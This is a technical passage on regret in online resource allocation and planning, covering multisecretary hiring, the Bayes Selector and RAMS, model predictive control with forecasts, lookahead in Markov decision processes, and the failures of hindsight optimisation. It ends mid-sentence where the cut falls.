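The average-demand benchmark is the reward of the best plan when the number of arrivals of each type equals its average. It is at least as high as the path oracle's expected reward, and it can be so much higher that a policy with constant regret against the oracle does not have constant regret against the benchmark.

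Suppose a manager fills 5,000 posts from 10,000 candidates, each worth 1 or 2, and on average 5,000 of them are worth 2. With exactly 5,000 2s, the best plan earns 10,000. With 40 more, the path oracle still earns 10,000, because there are no posts for the extra 2s. With 40 fewer, it earns 9,960. Its expected reward is only about 9,980, because shortfalls of 2s lower the reward and surpluses don't raise it. A manager who matches the path oracle on every sequence would therefore appear to have a regret of about 20 when compared with the best plan for average demand, and about 200 with a million candidates and half as many posts.

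The problem largely disappears with 6,000 posts, because there are almost certainly enough for all the 2s. Each missing 2 then lowers the reward by 1, and each extra 2 raises it by 1. Operations researchers call a plan "degenerate" if it gives a resource two different marginal values. With 5,000 posts, for example, one more post would add 1 to the reward and one fewer would subtract 2. Vera and Banerjee prove that the gap is at least of order √T whenever the plan for average demand is degenerate, provided the numbers of arrivals obey the central limit theorem.

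### Several resources and less regular arrivals

An airline faces a harder version of the problem, since a connecting passenger needs a seat on each of two flights. Before each decision, Vera and Banerjee's policy computes the best plan for the remaining seats, assuming average demand from then on. It accepts a request if the plan would accept at least half of the expected requests of that type. Average demand works much better for making these decisions than as a benchmark, because the policy makes a mistake only when its plan is far from the oracle's.

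The regret is again bounded by a constant, but a larger one. For independent arrivals, it is at most

103 × d × κ² × r_max × Σ_j 1/p_j,

where d is the number of resources and κ measures how strongly the best plan responds to changes in demand. The multisecretary problem has d = 1 and κ = 1. For three equally likely values, the formula gives 2,781 instead of 36, mainly because it relies on a cruder probability bound.

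The arrivals don't have to be independent. Vera and Banerjee consider, for each type j, the probability that the numbers of arrivals in the last t rounds differ from their averages by more than a fixed fraction of the expected number of type j. They require this probability to fall at least as fast as 1/t². Since the sum of 1/t² is finite, so is the expected number of mistakes. The condition covers Poisson arrivals, rates that vary over time within limits, and arrivals from a Markov chain that doesn't get stuck in a subset of its states. It fails if demand is strong or weak for the whole season and the airline never updates its forecast, because the difference from the average then grows in proportion to t.

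A similar policy works for matching problems, where each request needs one unit of any of several resources. The number of types must stay fixed, because if it grows with the number of arrivals, regret can be linear. The Bayes Selector isn't always the best policy, since it minimises the risk of a mistake in the current decision without accounting for how that decision affects the difficulty of later ones.

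### Continuous values

If values can be any number between 0 and 1, the manager can't avoid small mistakes. A sensible manager hires candidates above a threshold chosen so that about b of the t remaining candidates exceed it. The oracle's threshold depends on who turns up. If values are spread evenly, the two thresholds differ by about 1/√t. A new candidate falls between them with probability about 1/√t, and the resulting mistake loses about 1/√t, so the expected loss per decision is about 1/t. The total expected loss over T decisions is therefore about 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ... + 1/T, which is about log T.

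Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2022), in *Dynamic Resource Allocation*, report that Lueker and Bray proved log T is the best possible rate when the density of values never falls below some positive level. They themselves studied values that become rare near some point. In their main example, half the candidates are worth between 0 and ¼ and the other half between ¾ and 1. The share of candidates within a distance x of either edge of the gap is proportional to x^(1+β). With β = 0, the values are evenly spread on both sides. A larger β leaves fewer candidates near the gap, so the same error in the number of good candidates moves the threshold further. The 1% of candidates just above the gap cover a range of 0.005 when β = 0 and 0.035 when β = 1.

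An error of 1/√t in the share of candidates to hire now moves the threshold by about t^(−1/(2(1+β))). Multiplying by the 1/√t chance of a mistake and adding up the rounds gives a regret of order

T^(1/2 − 1/(2(1+β))).

Besbes and colleagues prove that no policy can improve on this rate for every distribution with a given β. Their proof compares two cases with half as many posts as candidates. Slightly more good candidates turn up than expected in the first case, and slightly fewer in the second. The probability of each case doesn't shrink as T grows. The oracle rejects candidates near the gap in the first case and hires them in the second. The manager has to decide on about √T of these candidates before knowing which case holds, and so makes about √T mistakes in one of the two. Each mistake loses about T^(−1/(2(1+β))).

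The table gives the rates for the hardest number of posts, sets constants to one, and omits logarithmic factors when β > 0.

| Values or policy | Regret | At a million candidates |
|---|---|---|
| A few distinct values | Constant | 1 |
| Density bounded below | log T | 14 |
| β = 1 | T^(1/4) | 32 |
| β = 2 | T^(1/3) | 100 |
| β = 3 | T^(3/8) | 178 |
| Any static policy | √T or more | 1,000 |

A constant bound can be less useful than one that grows with the number of candidates, T. Besbes and colleagues describe a distribution with 1,200 distinct values, the rarest of which has a probability of 1 in 360,600. Treating each value as a separate class bounds regret by a constant larger than 360,600. Grouping the values into two clusters with β = 1 instead gives a rate of about T^(1/4), or 32 for a million candidates before constants and logarithms.

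### A rule for gaps

The usual threshold policy is to hire any candidate in the top b/t of the distribution. Its regret is of order log T when values are evenly spread, but a single gap in the values raises it to order √T.

Suppose candidates' values are spread evenly over the ranges 0 to ¼ and ¾ to 1, and the manager has 510 open posts with 1,000 candidates still to come. The policy hires anyone in the top 51%, which includes a candidate worth 0.247. There is a 27% chance that at least 510 later candidates are worth ¾ or more, in which case hiring this one loses over ½. Rejecting the candidate risks much less, because if fewer than 510 such candidates arrive, the manager can fill the post with someone else from the lower group, at a loss that is almost always below 0.02.

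Besbes and colleagues therefore propose using the gap as the threshold whenever b/t is within a margin of √(2 × log t/t) of the share of candidates above it. For t = 1,000 the margin is about 0.12, so the manager hires everyone above the gap and nobody below it while b/t is between 0.38 and 0.62. This also prevents the opposite mistake of rejecting a candidate worth 0.751 and then having to give the post to someone worth less than ¼. Near the end, when the margin becomes too wide, the manager switches to a single fixed threshold.

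For evenly spread values with a gap, this rule reduces the regret from order √T to at most order (log T)², or from 1,000 to 191 at a million candidates, ignoring constants. For β > 0, it achieves the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors, and the rates are the same without a gap if the density falls to zero at a single point. A gap therefore raises regret mainly under the usual policy, while a scarcity of values near the threshold raises it under every policy.

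Gaps are common in order fulfilment, where a retailer decides which warehouse should supply each order. In the United States, deserts and mountains separate groups of the country's more than 40,000 zip codes. Besbes and colleagues show that a simple version with two warehouses is a multisecretary problem. Warehouses A and B are at opposite corners of a unit square. Each order comes from a random point, and the two warehouses together hold one unit for each order. An order's value is the distance saved by supplying it from A instead of B, and the units in A correspond to the posts.

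In the example, no orders come from a band across the middle of the square. The customers nearest the band on A's side are 0.8 from A and 1.2 from B, and those nearest it on B's side are 1.2 from A and 0.8 from B. If the retailer uses a unit from A for a customer on B's side and later has to supply a customer on A's side from B, the two assignments together add at least 0.8 to the total distance. The gap-aware rule reduces the risk of such mistakes.

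### Simulating futures with RAMS

The gap-aware rule requires the manager to know where the gaps are. Besbes and colleagues also propose a more general policy, Repeatedly Act using Multiple Simulations (RAMS), which needs only a simulator of future arrivals:

1. Observe the new arrival and simulate K possible futures.
2. For each action and each simulated future, add the immediate reward to the most that the remaining resources could earn with hindsight.
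3. Take the action with the highest average total.

In the multisecretary problem with b posts left, hiring someone means giving up the b-th best candidate in the simulated future. RAMS therefore hires a candidate whose value is at least the average of the b-th best values across simulated futures. With 510 posts and 1,000 candidates still to come, the b-th best value is about 0.75 in 27% of futures and about 0.24 in the rest. The average is about 0.38, which lies inside the gap in candidate values, so RAMS hires only candidates above the gap without needing explicit information about it. RAMS computes a threshold for each future and averages the thresholds, whereas the usual threshold policy averages demand and then computes a single threshold.

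RAMS also accounts for the size of each mistake. Suppose there is one post, the current candidate is worth 10, and the last candidate will be worth 11 with probability 60% and 1 otherwise. The Bayes Selector rejects the current candidate, because hiring is a mistake 60% of the time and rejecting only 40%. RAMS hires the candidate, because hiring loses 0.6 on average and rejecting loses 3.6. Vera and Banerjee describe a version of the Bayes Selector that also minimises this average loss.

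Besbes and colleagues prove that RAMS inherits the regret bound of another policy under two conditions:

- With t rounds to go, the other policy's action has an expected loss of at most Δ_t, whatever resources are left.
- No single action can lose more than a fixed amount.

The first condition must hold for all possible resource levels because RAMS may reach levels that the other policy would never reach. At each of them, RAMS picks the action with the lowest estimated loss, so apart from sampling error it does at least as well as the other policy would from there. If there are finitely many actions and K_t simulated futures with t rounds to go, its regret is at most

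Σ_t Δ_t + C × Σ_t K_t^(−1/η)

for any η above 2, where C is a constant that depends on η and the problem. RAMS doesn't need to know the other policy. It therefore has constant regret for packing and matching problems with a few types, and a version that fixes its threshold near the end matches the bounds for the gap-aware rule.

To keep the sampling term constant in theory, Besbes and colleagues use more than t² simulated futures when t rounds remain. With 1,000 rounds left, one decision takes over a million futures, and each future requires solving an optimisation problem for every action. An approximation that needs less computation is to calculate the marginal value of each resource in several simulated futures and accept a request if its reward exceeds the value of the resources it uses, averaged over those futures. Companies that already compute such values from a single forecast would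 only have to repeat the calculation for each future and average the results.

RAMS chooses as if the whole future would become known right after the current action. This does little harm if the player sees the arrivals whatever it does, but it fails when the player has to give up reward to get information. The horizon must also be known. When it is uncertain, applying RAMS directly can lead to linear regret against a benchmark for which a static policy achieves √T regret.

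### Results in simulations

Vera and Banerjee tested the Bayes Selector on packing problems of increasing size, running 100 simulations at each size. One problem had two resources and six types of request, with capacities that made the average-demand plan nearly degenerate. The Bayes Selector's regret stayed roughly constant and was lower than that of two other policies that recompute their plans. A static policy's regret was so much higher that they left it off the graph. In a second problem, with 20 resources and 15 types of request, all three replanning policies should in theory have constant regret, but the Bayes Selector still had the lowest by a wide margin.

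They also ran experiments on matching problems, where a policy with a guaranteed competitive ratio of about 0.63 started with 80 times the regret of the others, and its regret grew linearly. A constant competitive ratio, like that of the prophet inequality, does not rule out linear regret.

Besbes and colleagues simulated the multisecretary problem with half as many posts as candidates. For evenly spread values with a gap, regret grew like √T under the usual threshold policy and like (log T)² under both the gap-aware rule and RAMS, and RAMS had the lower regret of those two. Without a gap, the growth rates for β = 1, 2 and 3 matched the theory. In a packing problem with two resources and six types, the regret of RAMS was no higher than that of the Bayes Selector or another policy with constant regret.

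### Budgets that refill at random

In the multisecretary problem, the oracle's total doesn't depend on the order in which candidates arrive, but order matters if the budget can grow during the run, because resources that arrive late can't be used for earlier decisions. *Bayesian Online Multiple Testing* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies a company that runs a series of experiments and decides after each one whether to announce a discovery. The expected share of false discoveries must never exceed a set limit. If the limit is 5%, announcing a result with a 1% chance of being false adds 4 percentage points to the budget, while announcing one with a 20% chance uses 15.

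Several policies that have constant regret with a fixed budget have regret of order √T or T when the budget can be replenished. They rely on future additions to the budget and announce too many doubtful discoveries when it is low. Ao and colleagues require the budget to stay above a safety buffer, which grows like log T and differs between types of result. With finitely many types, this reduces the regret to order (log T)². For general distributions, they prove that √T is the best possible rate.

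## Planning with a limited forecast

The hiring manager knows the distribution of future candidates but sees none of them. Many other decision-makers can see a little way ahead, such as a driver whose navigation app shows the traffic on nearby roads, or a wind-farm operator with a forecast for the next few hours. If a policy sees the next k outcomes exactly and nothing beyond them, its regret against the path oracle depends on how k compares with the horizon T.

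### Model predictive control

Controllers for robots, power systems and data-centre cooling often use model predictive control (MPC), which repeats four steps:

1. Observe the current state and the forecast for the next k rounds.
2. Find the k actions with the lowest total cost over those rounds, plus a terminal cost that stands for everything afterwards.
3. Take only the first of these actions.
4. In the next round, observe the new state and a forecast that reaches one round further, and plan again.

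Yu and colleagues analyse MPC for linear systems with quadratic costs. In the simplest case, the state x is a single number, such as a drone's distance from its path. The action u is a correction, and w is a disturbance such as a gust of wind:

x_{t+1} = A × x_t + B × u_t + w_t, with a cost of Q × x_t² + R × u_t² in each round.

Let A, B, Q and R all equal 1, and let P × x² be the lowest total cost from state x over a long run without disturbances. The controller chooses u to minimise x² + u² + P(x + u)², so u = −x × P/(1 + P). Substituting this back gives P² = P + 1, so P = 1.618. The best correction removes 61.8% of the deviation in each round. The remaining share, F = 0.382, is the closed-loop factor.

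If the controller knows all future disturbances, its best action far from the end of the run is

u_t = −0.618 × (x_t + w_t + F × w_{t+1} + F² × w_{t+2} + ...).

Each disturbance has F times the weight of the one before it. The effect of a correction shrinks by the factor F in every round, so preparing now for a disturbance ten rounds away helps little. MPC with the terminal cost P × x² uses the same formula but includes only the first k disturbances.

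To turn the missing terms into regret, we can use a formula from Zhang, Li and Li (2021), in *On the Regret Analysis of Online LQR Control with Predictions*. In the example, it gives

regret = Σ_t (1 + P) × (u_t − u*_t)²,

where u*_t is what the path oracle would do from the state the controller has actually reached, as in compensated coupling. Suppose the disturbances are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected regret per round is then

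F^(2k) + F^(2k+2) + F^(2k+4) + ... = F^(2k)/(1 − F²).

One more forecast step removes the first term of this sum. The value of that extra step is therefore multiplied by F², or 0.146, for each step the controller already has.

| Forecast steps | Regret per round | Regret over 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.171 | 11,708 |
| 1 | 0.171 | 1,708 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 249 |
| 3 | 0.0036 | 36 |
| 4 | 0.00053 | 5.3 |
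| 5 | 0.000077 | 0.8 |

The path oracle's own cost is 0.447 per round. The table leaves out a constant that comes from the end of the run.

### A window of order log T

Yu and colleagues prove that the regret of MPC is of order

c^(2k) × T + 1

for some c below 1 that depends on the system. In the example, c is F. The bound also covers disturbances that are correlated or that an adversary picks from a bounded set. In their simulation of a vehicle following a figure-of-eight path for 200 rounds, regret fell exponentially as the forecast grew longer.

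With a fixed forecast window, regret generally grows linearly in T. A five-step window keeps the T-dependent term below 1 over 10,000 rounds, but the term grows to about 77,000 over a billion rounds. To keep it constant, the window length k must grow like log T/(2 × log(1/c)). For c = 0.382, that is 4.8 steps for 10,000 rounds, 7.2 for a million and 10.8 for a billion. No policy can keep regret bounded in every system with a window that grows more slowly than log T, because in some systems even the best policy has regret of order c^(2k) × (T − k).

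Some problems need less foresight. Suppose a fair coin flip decides whether every disturbance is 1 or every disturbance is −1. One forecast step then reveals the whole future, and the best policy using that forecast matches the oracle's average cost. MPC doesn't, because it treats disturbances beyond its window as zero. When every disturbance is 1, MPC with one forecast step settles at x = 0.618 and u = −1, for a cost of 1.382 per round, while the oracle holds x at 0 for a cost of 1.

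A fixed window can also be enough for sublinear regret if nothing disturbs the system. Muthirayan, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Online Learning for Predictive Control with Provable Regret Guarantees*, study this case under a condition that makes MPC stable. Their controller is given a fixed number of future cost functions but not A and B, so it first estimates A and B by applying random inputs and then runs MPC on the estimates. After m rounds of random inputs, the estimates are off by about 1/√m, which leads to the same trade-off as the mail filter's questions and the same regret rate, T^(2/3).

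Forecasts of costs, such as electricity prices, are about as useful as forecasts of disturbances. *Online Optimal Control with Linear Dynamics and Predictions* (Li, Chen and Li, 2019) describes a method that starts from a plan made without a forecast and improves it by gradient steps, which takes less computation than solving the whole k-step problem. A window of k rounds allows about k/p gradient steps, where p is larger for systems that respond more slowly to the controller. Regret again falls exponentially as the window grows, and a lower bound nearly matches this rate.

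### What the stability assumptions rule out

The result of Yu and colleagues needs two assumptions. One is that the system is *stabilisable*, meaning that some rule u = −K × x brings every deviation back towards zero. If the state doubles in every round and B = 0, the controller cannot influence it, and costs grow without bound even for the oracle.

The system must also be *detectable*, meaning that any deviation that would grow by itself shows up in the costs. Suppose the state x doubles in every round unless corrected, a correction u costs u², and the state costs nothing until the end, when it costs x². An MPC controller with no terminal cost and a window that stops short of the end makes no corrections, because the state costs nothing within that window. Starting from x = 1, the state passes a million after 20 rounds. A controller that planned for the final cost would halve the state in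 each round, for a total cost of about 3.

A poor terminal cost can do similar damage when both assumptions hold. In the first example, a controller with one forecast step and no terminal cost minimises x² + u². It can't change the current x, so it always chooses u = 0. The state then follows a random walk, and the expected cost over 10,000 rounds is about 50 million, compared with about 4,500 for the oracle. With two steps, the plan includes the next state, so the controller halves the deviation in every round.

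Zhang and colleagues base the terminal cost on the highest costs that can occur, which keeps MPC stable even if Q and R change over time. *Online Tracking with Predictions for Nonlinear Systems with Koopman Linear Embedding* (2026) instead uses no terminal cost but requires a minimum window length. It extends the log T result to nonlinear systems that become exactly linear when described by a larger set of variables.

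### Forecast errors

Suppose the forecast for i rounds ahead has an error with variance σ_i², and that the errors are independent of one another and of the disturbances. The regret per round in the example becomes

Σ_{i<k} F^(2i) × σ_i² + Σ_{i≥k} F^(2i).

Extending the window by one step replaces the variance of a disturbance, which is 1, with the variance of the forecast error. This helps only while the error variance is below 1.

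If the error variance is 0.3 for the current round and rises by 0.3 with each further round, the best window is three steps. Regret over 10,000 rounds is then 4,103, compared with 4,708 for one step and about 4,112 for a very long window. Window length hardly matters here beyond two steps. Errors about the current round account for 3,000 of the 4,103, so a better short-range forecast would help far more than a longer one. Regret is linear for every window because the errors don't shrink over time.

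Zhang and colleagues prove a bound with the same two parts for costs that change over time. One part shrinks exponentially as the window gets longer. The other sums the squared forecast errors within the window, with exponentially less weight on errors further ahead. Both parts are larger for systems that return slowly to their target, so the choice of window matters more for those systems.

The exact formula for regret no longer applies if the system is nonlinear or the actions have limits. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Bounded-Regret MPC via Perturbation Analysis*, instead bound the distance e_t between the controller's action and the oracle's. They require that a change in the data far ahead has little effect on the best action now. If the window is long enough and the errors are small enough, regret is at most of order

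√(C × Σ_t e_t²) + Σ_t e_t²,

where C is the oracle's total cost. This can be much weaker than the linear-quadratic result. With C = 10,000 and squared errors that add up to 1, the bound is 101 instead of about 1, constants aside. But it still gives sublinear regret if C is at most proportional to T and the sum of squared errors is sublinear.

*Empirical Study of Dynamic Regret in Online Model Predictive Control* (Nguyen, 2025) tested these predictions on a linear system with two state variables over 100 rounds. When only the disturbance forecasts contained errors, longer windows usually helped. But at the highest noise level, where the errors were larger than the disturbances, the best window was 20 rounds, and regret was higher for every window from 30 to 100. The controller still needed a window of more than ten rounds, probably because it also had to follow a moving target, which it could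 forecast exactly.

Errors in the whole model did more harm. At noise levels above a threshold of about 0.2, a fifth of the maximum tested, the controller chose larger and larger inputs and its costs exploded. Nguyen also trained a neural network to forecast all the data, and measured the controller's regret at several stages of training:

| Training steps | 10-round window | 20-round window | 50-round window | 100-round window |
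|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 727 | 3,073 | 10 million | 260 billion |
| 50 | 26.9 | 31.7 | 35.2 | 35.4 |
| 1,000 | 40.9 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 50,000 | 35.9 | 2.2 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

With the poorly trained network, the shortest window was best. With the well-trained one, 50 rounds were as good as 100.

A controller can also learn which forecasts to trust. *Self-Adaptive Learning and Model Predictive Control for Tracking Unknown Dynamics* (2026) describes one that chooses among several predictors according to their past errors. Its expected regret is at most a constant times the best predictor's total error over the planning windows, plus a term of order √T. The choice of predictor therefore adds only sublinear regret, but total regret can still be linear if the best predictor keeps making errors.

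### Foresight in Markov decision processes

Foresight shifts the controller's action by a predictable amount in the linear system, but in a Markov decision process it can also let an agent wait for a rare opportunity. *Reinforcement Learning with Lookahead Information* (Merlis, 2024) considers agents that see the rewards of all actions in the current round before choosing one.

Suppose an episode lasts up to ten rounds and the agent has 11 actions. One action waits, and each of the other ten ends the episode, paying 1 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise. An agent without foresight earns 0.01 per episode on average. An agent with one step of foresight waits until it sees an action that pays, then takes it. It sees up to 100 draws per episode, so it succeeds in about 63% of episodes. Over 1,000 episodes, the first agent collects about 10 and the second about 634. This difference grows in proportion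 to the number of episodes, and an agent without foresight cannot close it by learning.

Seeing where actions lead can be worth even more. Suppose an agent has 20 rounds to make ten moves along a chain. In each round, it can stay where it is or take one of nine other actions, each of which moves it forward with probability 10% and otherwise ends the episode with no reward. Without foresight, its chance of reaching the end is at most one in ten billion. With one step of foresight, it moves only when it sees that at least one action will take it forward. This happens in 61% of rounds, so it usually reaches the end.

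An agent that has foresight still needs to learn how to use it. Merlis compares it with the best agent that has the same foresight. One approach is to treat the observed rewards as part of the state, but with 11 actions that pay 0 or 1, this multiplies the number of states by 2,048. Merlis keeps the original states and uses the equation

V_h(s) = E[max_a {R(a) + expected V_{h+1} after action a}],

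where V_h(s) is the most the agent can expect from state s in round h onwards. The maximum is inside the expectation because the agent sees the rewards R before it chooses. Average rewards therefore aren't enough to plan with. The agent stores the full sets of rewards it has seen in each state, finds the best action for each set, and averages the results.

The algorithm also adds bonuses for uncertainty, as UCB1 does. With S states, A actions and M episodes of H rounds, its regret is of order √(H³ × S × A × M), up to logarithmic factors. A similar algorithm for agents that see the next states also has regret of order √M.

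### Why exact planning becomes hard

Computing the best plan can be intractable when an agent sees two or more steps ahead, even if it knows the model. In *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead*, Pla, Richard and colleagues (2025) consider agents that see which states every possible sequence of k actions would reach. They give a polynomial-time method for finding the best plan when k = 1 and prove that the problem is NP-hard for every larger k.

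The proof can be pictured as an agent deciding when to go through a gate. In each round, the agent sees which five doors, drawn at random from a hundred, are behind the gate. It can go through or wait for another draw. Once through, it sees the prize behind each door and takes the best. To decide whether to wait, the agent has to know which sets of doors have a high expected best prize. Even finding the best set is NP-hard when the total number of doors and the number drawn can grow.

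This proof needed a discount factor very close to 1, so that waiting barely reduced the agent's return. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Transition Lookahead* (Pla, Richard and colleagues, 2026) removes this condition by giving the agent just enough reward to make waiting worthwhile. Exact planning is therefore NP-hard at every fixed discount factor.

Near-optimal planning is possible in polynomial time for any fixed k. The 2026 method draws N random tables, each listing where every action would lead from every state. It then solves a smaller problem in which the future consists only of these tables. When the agent sees its real forecast, it plans through those k steps and uses the precomputed values for what follows.

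In theory, the method requires a very large amount of computation. For ten states, four actions, two steps of foresight, a discount factor of 0.9 and an error of 10% of the maximum value, N is about 80 million, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The smaller problem then has about 6 × 10¹⁶ states. However, in tests on controlling storage at a wind farm, the method substantially outperformed an earlier one that commits to a block of actions after each forecast.

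### Choosing when to look ahead

Committing to blocks makes planning easier because the agent uses up one forecast before it sees the next, but a fixed block length can waste the forecast. *Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Lookahead Information Via Adaptive Batching* (Merlis, 2026) shows this with a tree of choices. The agent has four actions and ten steps of foresight. After one preliminary step, it enters a tree with about a million endpoints, each with about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a reward of 1. From the root of the tree, the agent can see all the endpoints, and there is a 63% chance that at least one has a reward. But a ten-step block that starts one step earlier ends just before the rewards become visible. No fixed block length gives an average reward above 1/256.

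MPC can fail here too if it computes the value of each state only from what comes after it. Suppose the agent must first choose between the tree and a path to a sure reward of 0.001. Each endpoint of the tree has almost no expected value on its own, but the tree is valuable because the agent will see which endpoint has the reward before choosing a route. If MPC values the endpoints one at a time, the calculation leaves out this advantage and the agent may take the path instead.

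Merlis therefore lets the agent choose the block length B according to its state and the round:

V_h(s) = max_B E[best reward over the next B rounds + V_{h+B}(state reached)],

where the agent sees the B rounds before it plans them. In the tree example, it looks one step ahead at first and ten steps ahead from the root. Dynamic programming can solve this equation efficiently, with simulated forecasts to estimate the expectation, because each block starts with new information.

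If the agent also has to learn the model, its regret over M episodes is of order √(H³ × S × M × k), up to logarithmic factors. The number of actions doesn't appear because the agent sees what each of them would do. The bound has a second term of order H³ × S² × k. With ten states (S), ten rounds per episode (H) and five steps of foresight (k), this term alone exceeds the largest possible total reward until M reaches 50,000. Regret here is measured against the best policy that also works in blocks. Such a policy ignores new information until its current block ends, so regret against the best possible use of the forecast may still be linear.

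### Using foresight only as a benchmark

An engineer can also design a controller without foresight by minimizing its regret against an oracle that has it. Polatov and Sabag (2026), in *Regret-Optimal Control for Finite-State Systems*, compute the controller with the smallest worst-case regret against a chosen policy that sees k disturbances ahead. The minimum regret may still be large because the controller can't see future disturbances.

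The controller can't compute what the benchmark is doing now, because that depends on future disturbances, but it can compute what the benchmark did k rounds ago. Polatov and Sabag therefore pair the controller's current reward with the benchmark's reward from k rounds earlier. The controller needs to track only its own state, the benchmark's state k rounds ago and the last k disturbances.

In each round, the controller picks the action that minimises the worst-case sum of the current reward difference and the discounted future regret. Repeating this calculation for all states converges to a unique solution, and a separate calculation covers the first k rounds. With S states and D possible disturbances, the controller must distinguish S² × D^k cases. For a shop with 40 stock levels and 24 levels of demand, that is 38,400 cases for k = 1 and about 22 million for k = 3.

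Polatov and Sabag simulated such a shop with demand that switched at random between quiet and busy periods. The table shows discounted costs for different average demands in the two kinds of period.

| Policy | Demand 4 or 7 | Demand 8 or 11 | Demand 16 or 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans for an average demand of 5 | 19.0 | 45.2 | 113.0 |
| Plans for the worst case | 57.5 | 51.4 | 72.2 |
| Minimises worst-case regret, k = 1 | 44.3 | 41.9 | 78.9 |
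| Minimises worst-case regret, k = 2 | 39.9 | 38.5 | 82.0 |

The policy that plans for an average demand of 5 has the lowest cost when demand is near 5 and by far the highest when demand is much greater. The regret-minimising policies avoid such large losses without knowing the distribution of demand, and at intermediate demand they do better than both other policies. A longer look-ahead for the benchmark doesn't always improve the controller. At the highest demand, k = 1 does better than k = 2, because knowing future demand then makes little difference to the best order.

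## Planning by simulating possible futures

Most planners have no forecast of the actual future, only a simulator that generates possible ones, and they must act without knowing which will happen. A common method, called *hindsight optimisation* or averaging over clairvoyance, is to solve each simulated future as if it were certain and average the results. RAMS, the policy for hiring and order fulfilment, uses this method. For each action, it averages the most it could earn with hindsight in each simulated future, then takes the action with the highest average.

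*Efficient Parking Search using Shared Fleet Data* (2024) applies the method to drivers looking for a parking space. Each simulated future fixes when every space will be free, so a solver for problems without uncertainty can solve it, often with less computation than the original problem needs. But the estimated search times are too short, because the solver has advance information about which spaces will be free.

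This error is part of the method. The planner estimates

E[max over plans of the reward in the simulated future],

but can actually earn only

max over policies of E[reward in the actual future].

The estimate is never lower than the true value, because a plan made for one known future does at least as well in that future as a single policy used for all of them. The overestimate can lead the planner to choose a bad action over a good one when it is larger for the bad action.

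### The two doors

A prize of 10 is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. A player in the lobby can take a safe payment of 6 and leave, pay 1 to look at a camera that shows where the prize is, or go straight to the doors. A player who goes to the doors must open exactly one.

| First action | Averaged estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Take the safe payment | 6 | 6 |
| Look, then go to the doors | 9 | 9 |
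| Go straight to the doors | 10 | 5 |

In every simulated future, the planner is given the prize's location and opens the right door. Looking therefore seems to reduce the reward by 1 and achieve nothing, so the player guesses a door without looking and earns 5 on average.

Over 1,000 games, this player earns about 5,000, while the best policy without foresight earns 9,000 and even always taking the safe payment would earn 6,000. Regret against the path oracle is 5 per game, of which 1 is the value of perfect information and 4 is planning error. More simulations don't reduce the planning error, because they only estimate the wrong quantity more accurately.

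The same error can also make a player look too often. Suppose the player is already at the doors and can still use the camera or take the safe payment. The planner now correctly estimates each door at 5, and it estimates looking at 9, so the player looks. But a broken camera that costs 1 and shows nothing also gets an estimate of 9, so the player would pay for it again and again. This happens because the planner computes each estimate as if the player will know the whole future after any action.

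Arora, Choudhury and Scherer (2018), in *Hindsight is Only 50/50*, define an "informative action" as one that yields an observation but that nobody who already knew the state would take. In their example, a tiger is behind one of two doors, opening the other door pays 100, and listening costs 1 and reveals where the tiger is. They put the hindsight estimate at 100 for opening a door and 99 for listening, and conclude that the method opens a door without listening. However, the 100 assumes that the planner can pick a different door in each simulated case. For any particular door, their formula gives 50, so the method would listen.

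Their other example holds up better. A drone starts in the middle of a three-by-three grid and gets 100 points for reaching a car in one of the other eight cells. It loses 1 point for each move and 2 for climbing, which shows it the whole grid. In hindsight, setting off in an arbitrary direction loses only 1.5 points on average, because the planner is assumed to know the shortest way to the car from the next cell. The drone therefore never climbs and averages 34.1 points, compared with 96 for a drone that climbs first. Knowing the car's position would add 63.9 points to its average, so not giving up 2 points to climb leaves it 61.9 points worse off.

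### When the method works

If the player learned where the prize was just before choosing a door, going straight to the doors would really be worth 10. Hindsight optimisation can work when the uncertainty resolves regardless of the policy, as with demand or the weather. It fails when the planner's actions determine what it learns.

In *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* (2022), Sinclair, Frujeri and colleagues study problems where actions never affect the uncertain inputs. They define the *hindsight bias* in a state as how much the method overestimates the value of the action it chooses, minus how much it overestimates the value of the best action. The method's regret against the best policy without foresight is at most the sum of the expected biases in the states it reaches. In the door game, the bias is 5 − 0 = 5 and the actual loss is 4. When the task is to pack independently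 arriving items into bins, the total regret stays below a constant.

Even when actions can't affect the inputs, the method can have linear regret. Sinclair and colleagues show this with a game in which a player may take one of three boxes and must decide on each before seeing what it contains. The first is worth between 0 and 1, and the others between 0 and 0.9, with all values in each range equally likely. The first box has the highest mean, 0.5. But the better of the other two is worth 0.6 on average, so the method rejects the first box and gets an average of 0.45. If the game repeats, the loss of 0.05 per game adds up to linear regret. The contents become known whatever the player does, but only after the decision. In hiring, by contrast, one of the two decisions is nearly always safe, so knowing the future would rarely change the choice.

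Sinclair and colleagues also applied the method to a cloud provider that assigns virtual machines to physical servers. Solving a planning problem for every request would take too long, so they computed the hindsight values in advance from recorded requests and trained a neural network to favour actions with high values. Recorded requests are enough because customers' requests don't depend on where the provider places earlier ones. In a simulation with 80 servers, the network kept 4.3 fewer servers running than a standard packing rule, close to the upper limit of 5.0. Ordinary reinforcement learning did slightly worse than the packing rule. On records from five real clusters, the savings ranged from 0.02 to 3.2 servers and were statistically significant in three.

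### Planning over beliefs

The direct remedy is to plan over beliefs. A belief is a probability distribution over what the planner doesn't know, and the planner treats it as part of the state. In the door game, the belief starts at 50:50 and stays there if the player goes straight to the doors, so that action is worth 5. After looking, the player is certain, so looking is worth 10 − 1 = 9. The calculation gives the right answer because it includes what the player learns from each action.

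The number of possible beliefs grows very quickly. With three actions and two possible observations per round, there are about 60 million histories after ten rounds. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* that exact planning is PSPACE-hard in general, so it is at least as hard as any problem in NP.

Practical planners therefore explore only part of the tree of beliefs. POMCP, a widely used method, simulates random paths through the tree and concentrates on actions that have done well so far. With unlimited time it finds the right action. *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024) explains why it can fail when time is short. Gathering information delays the reward, and a simulation shows the benefit only if the right sequence of actions happens to follow. POMCP then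 simulates information-gathering actions too rarely to estimate their value.

### Looking one observation ahead

A much cheaper method considers one observation at a time. The planner calculates

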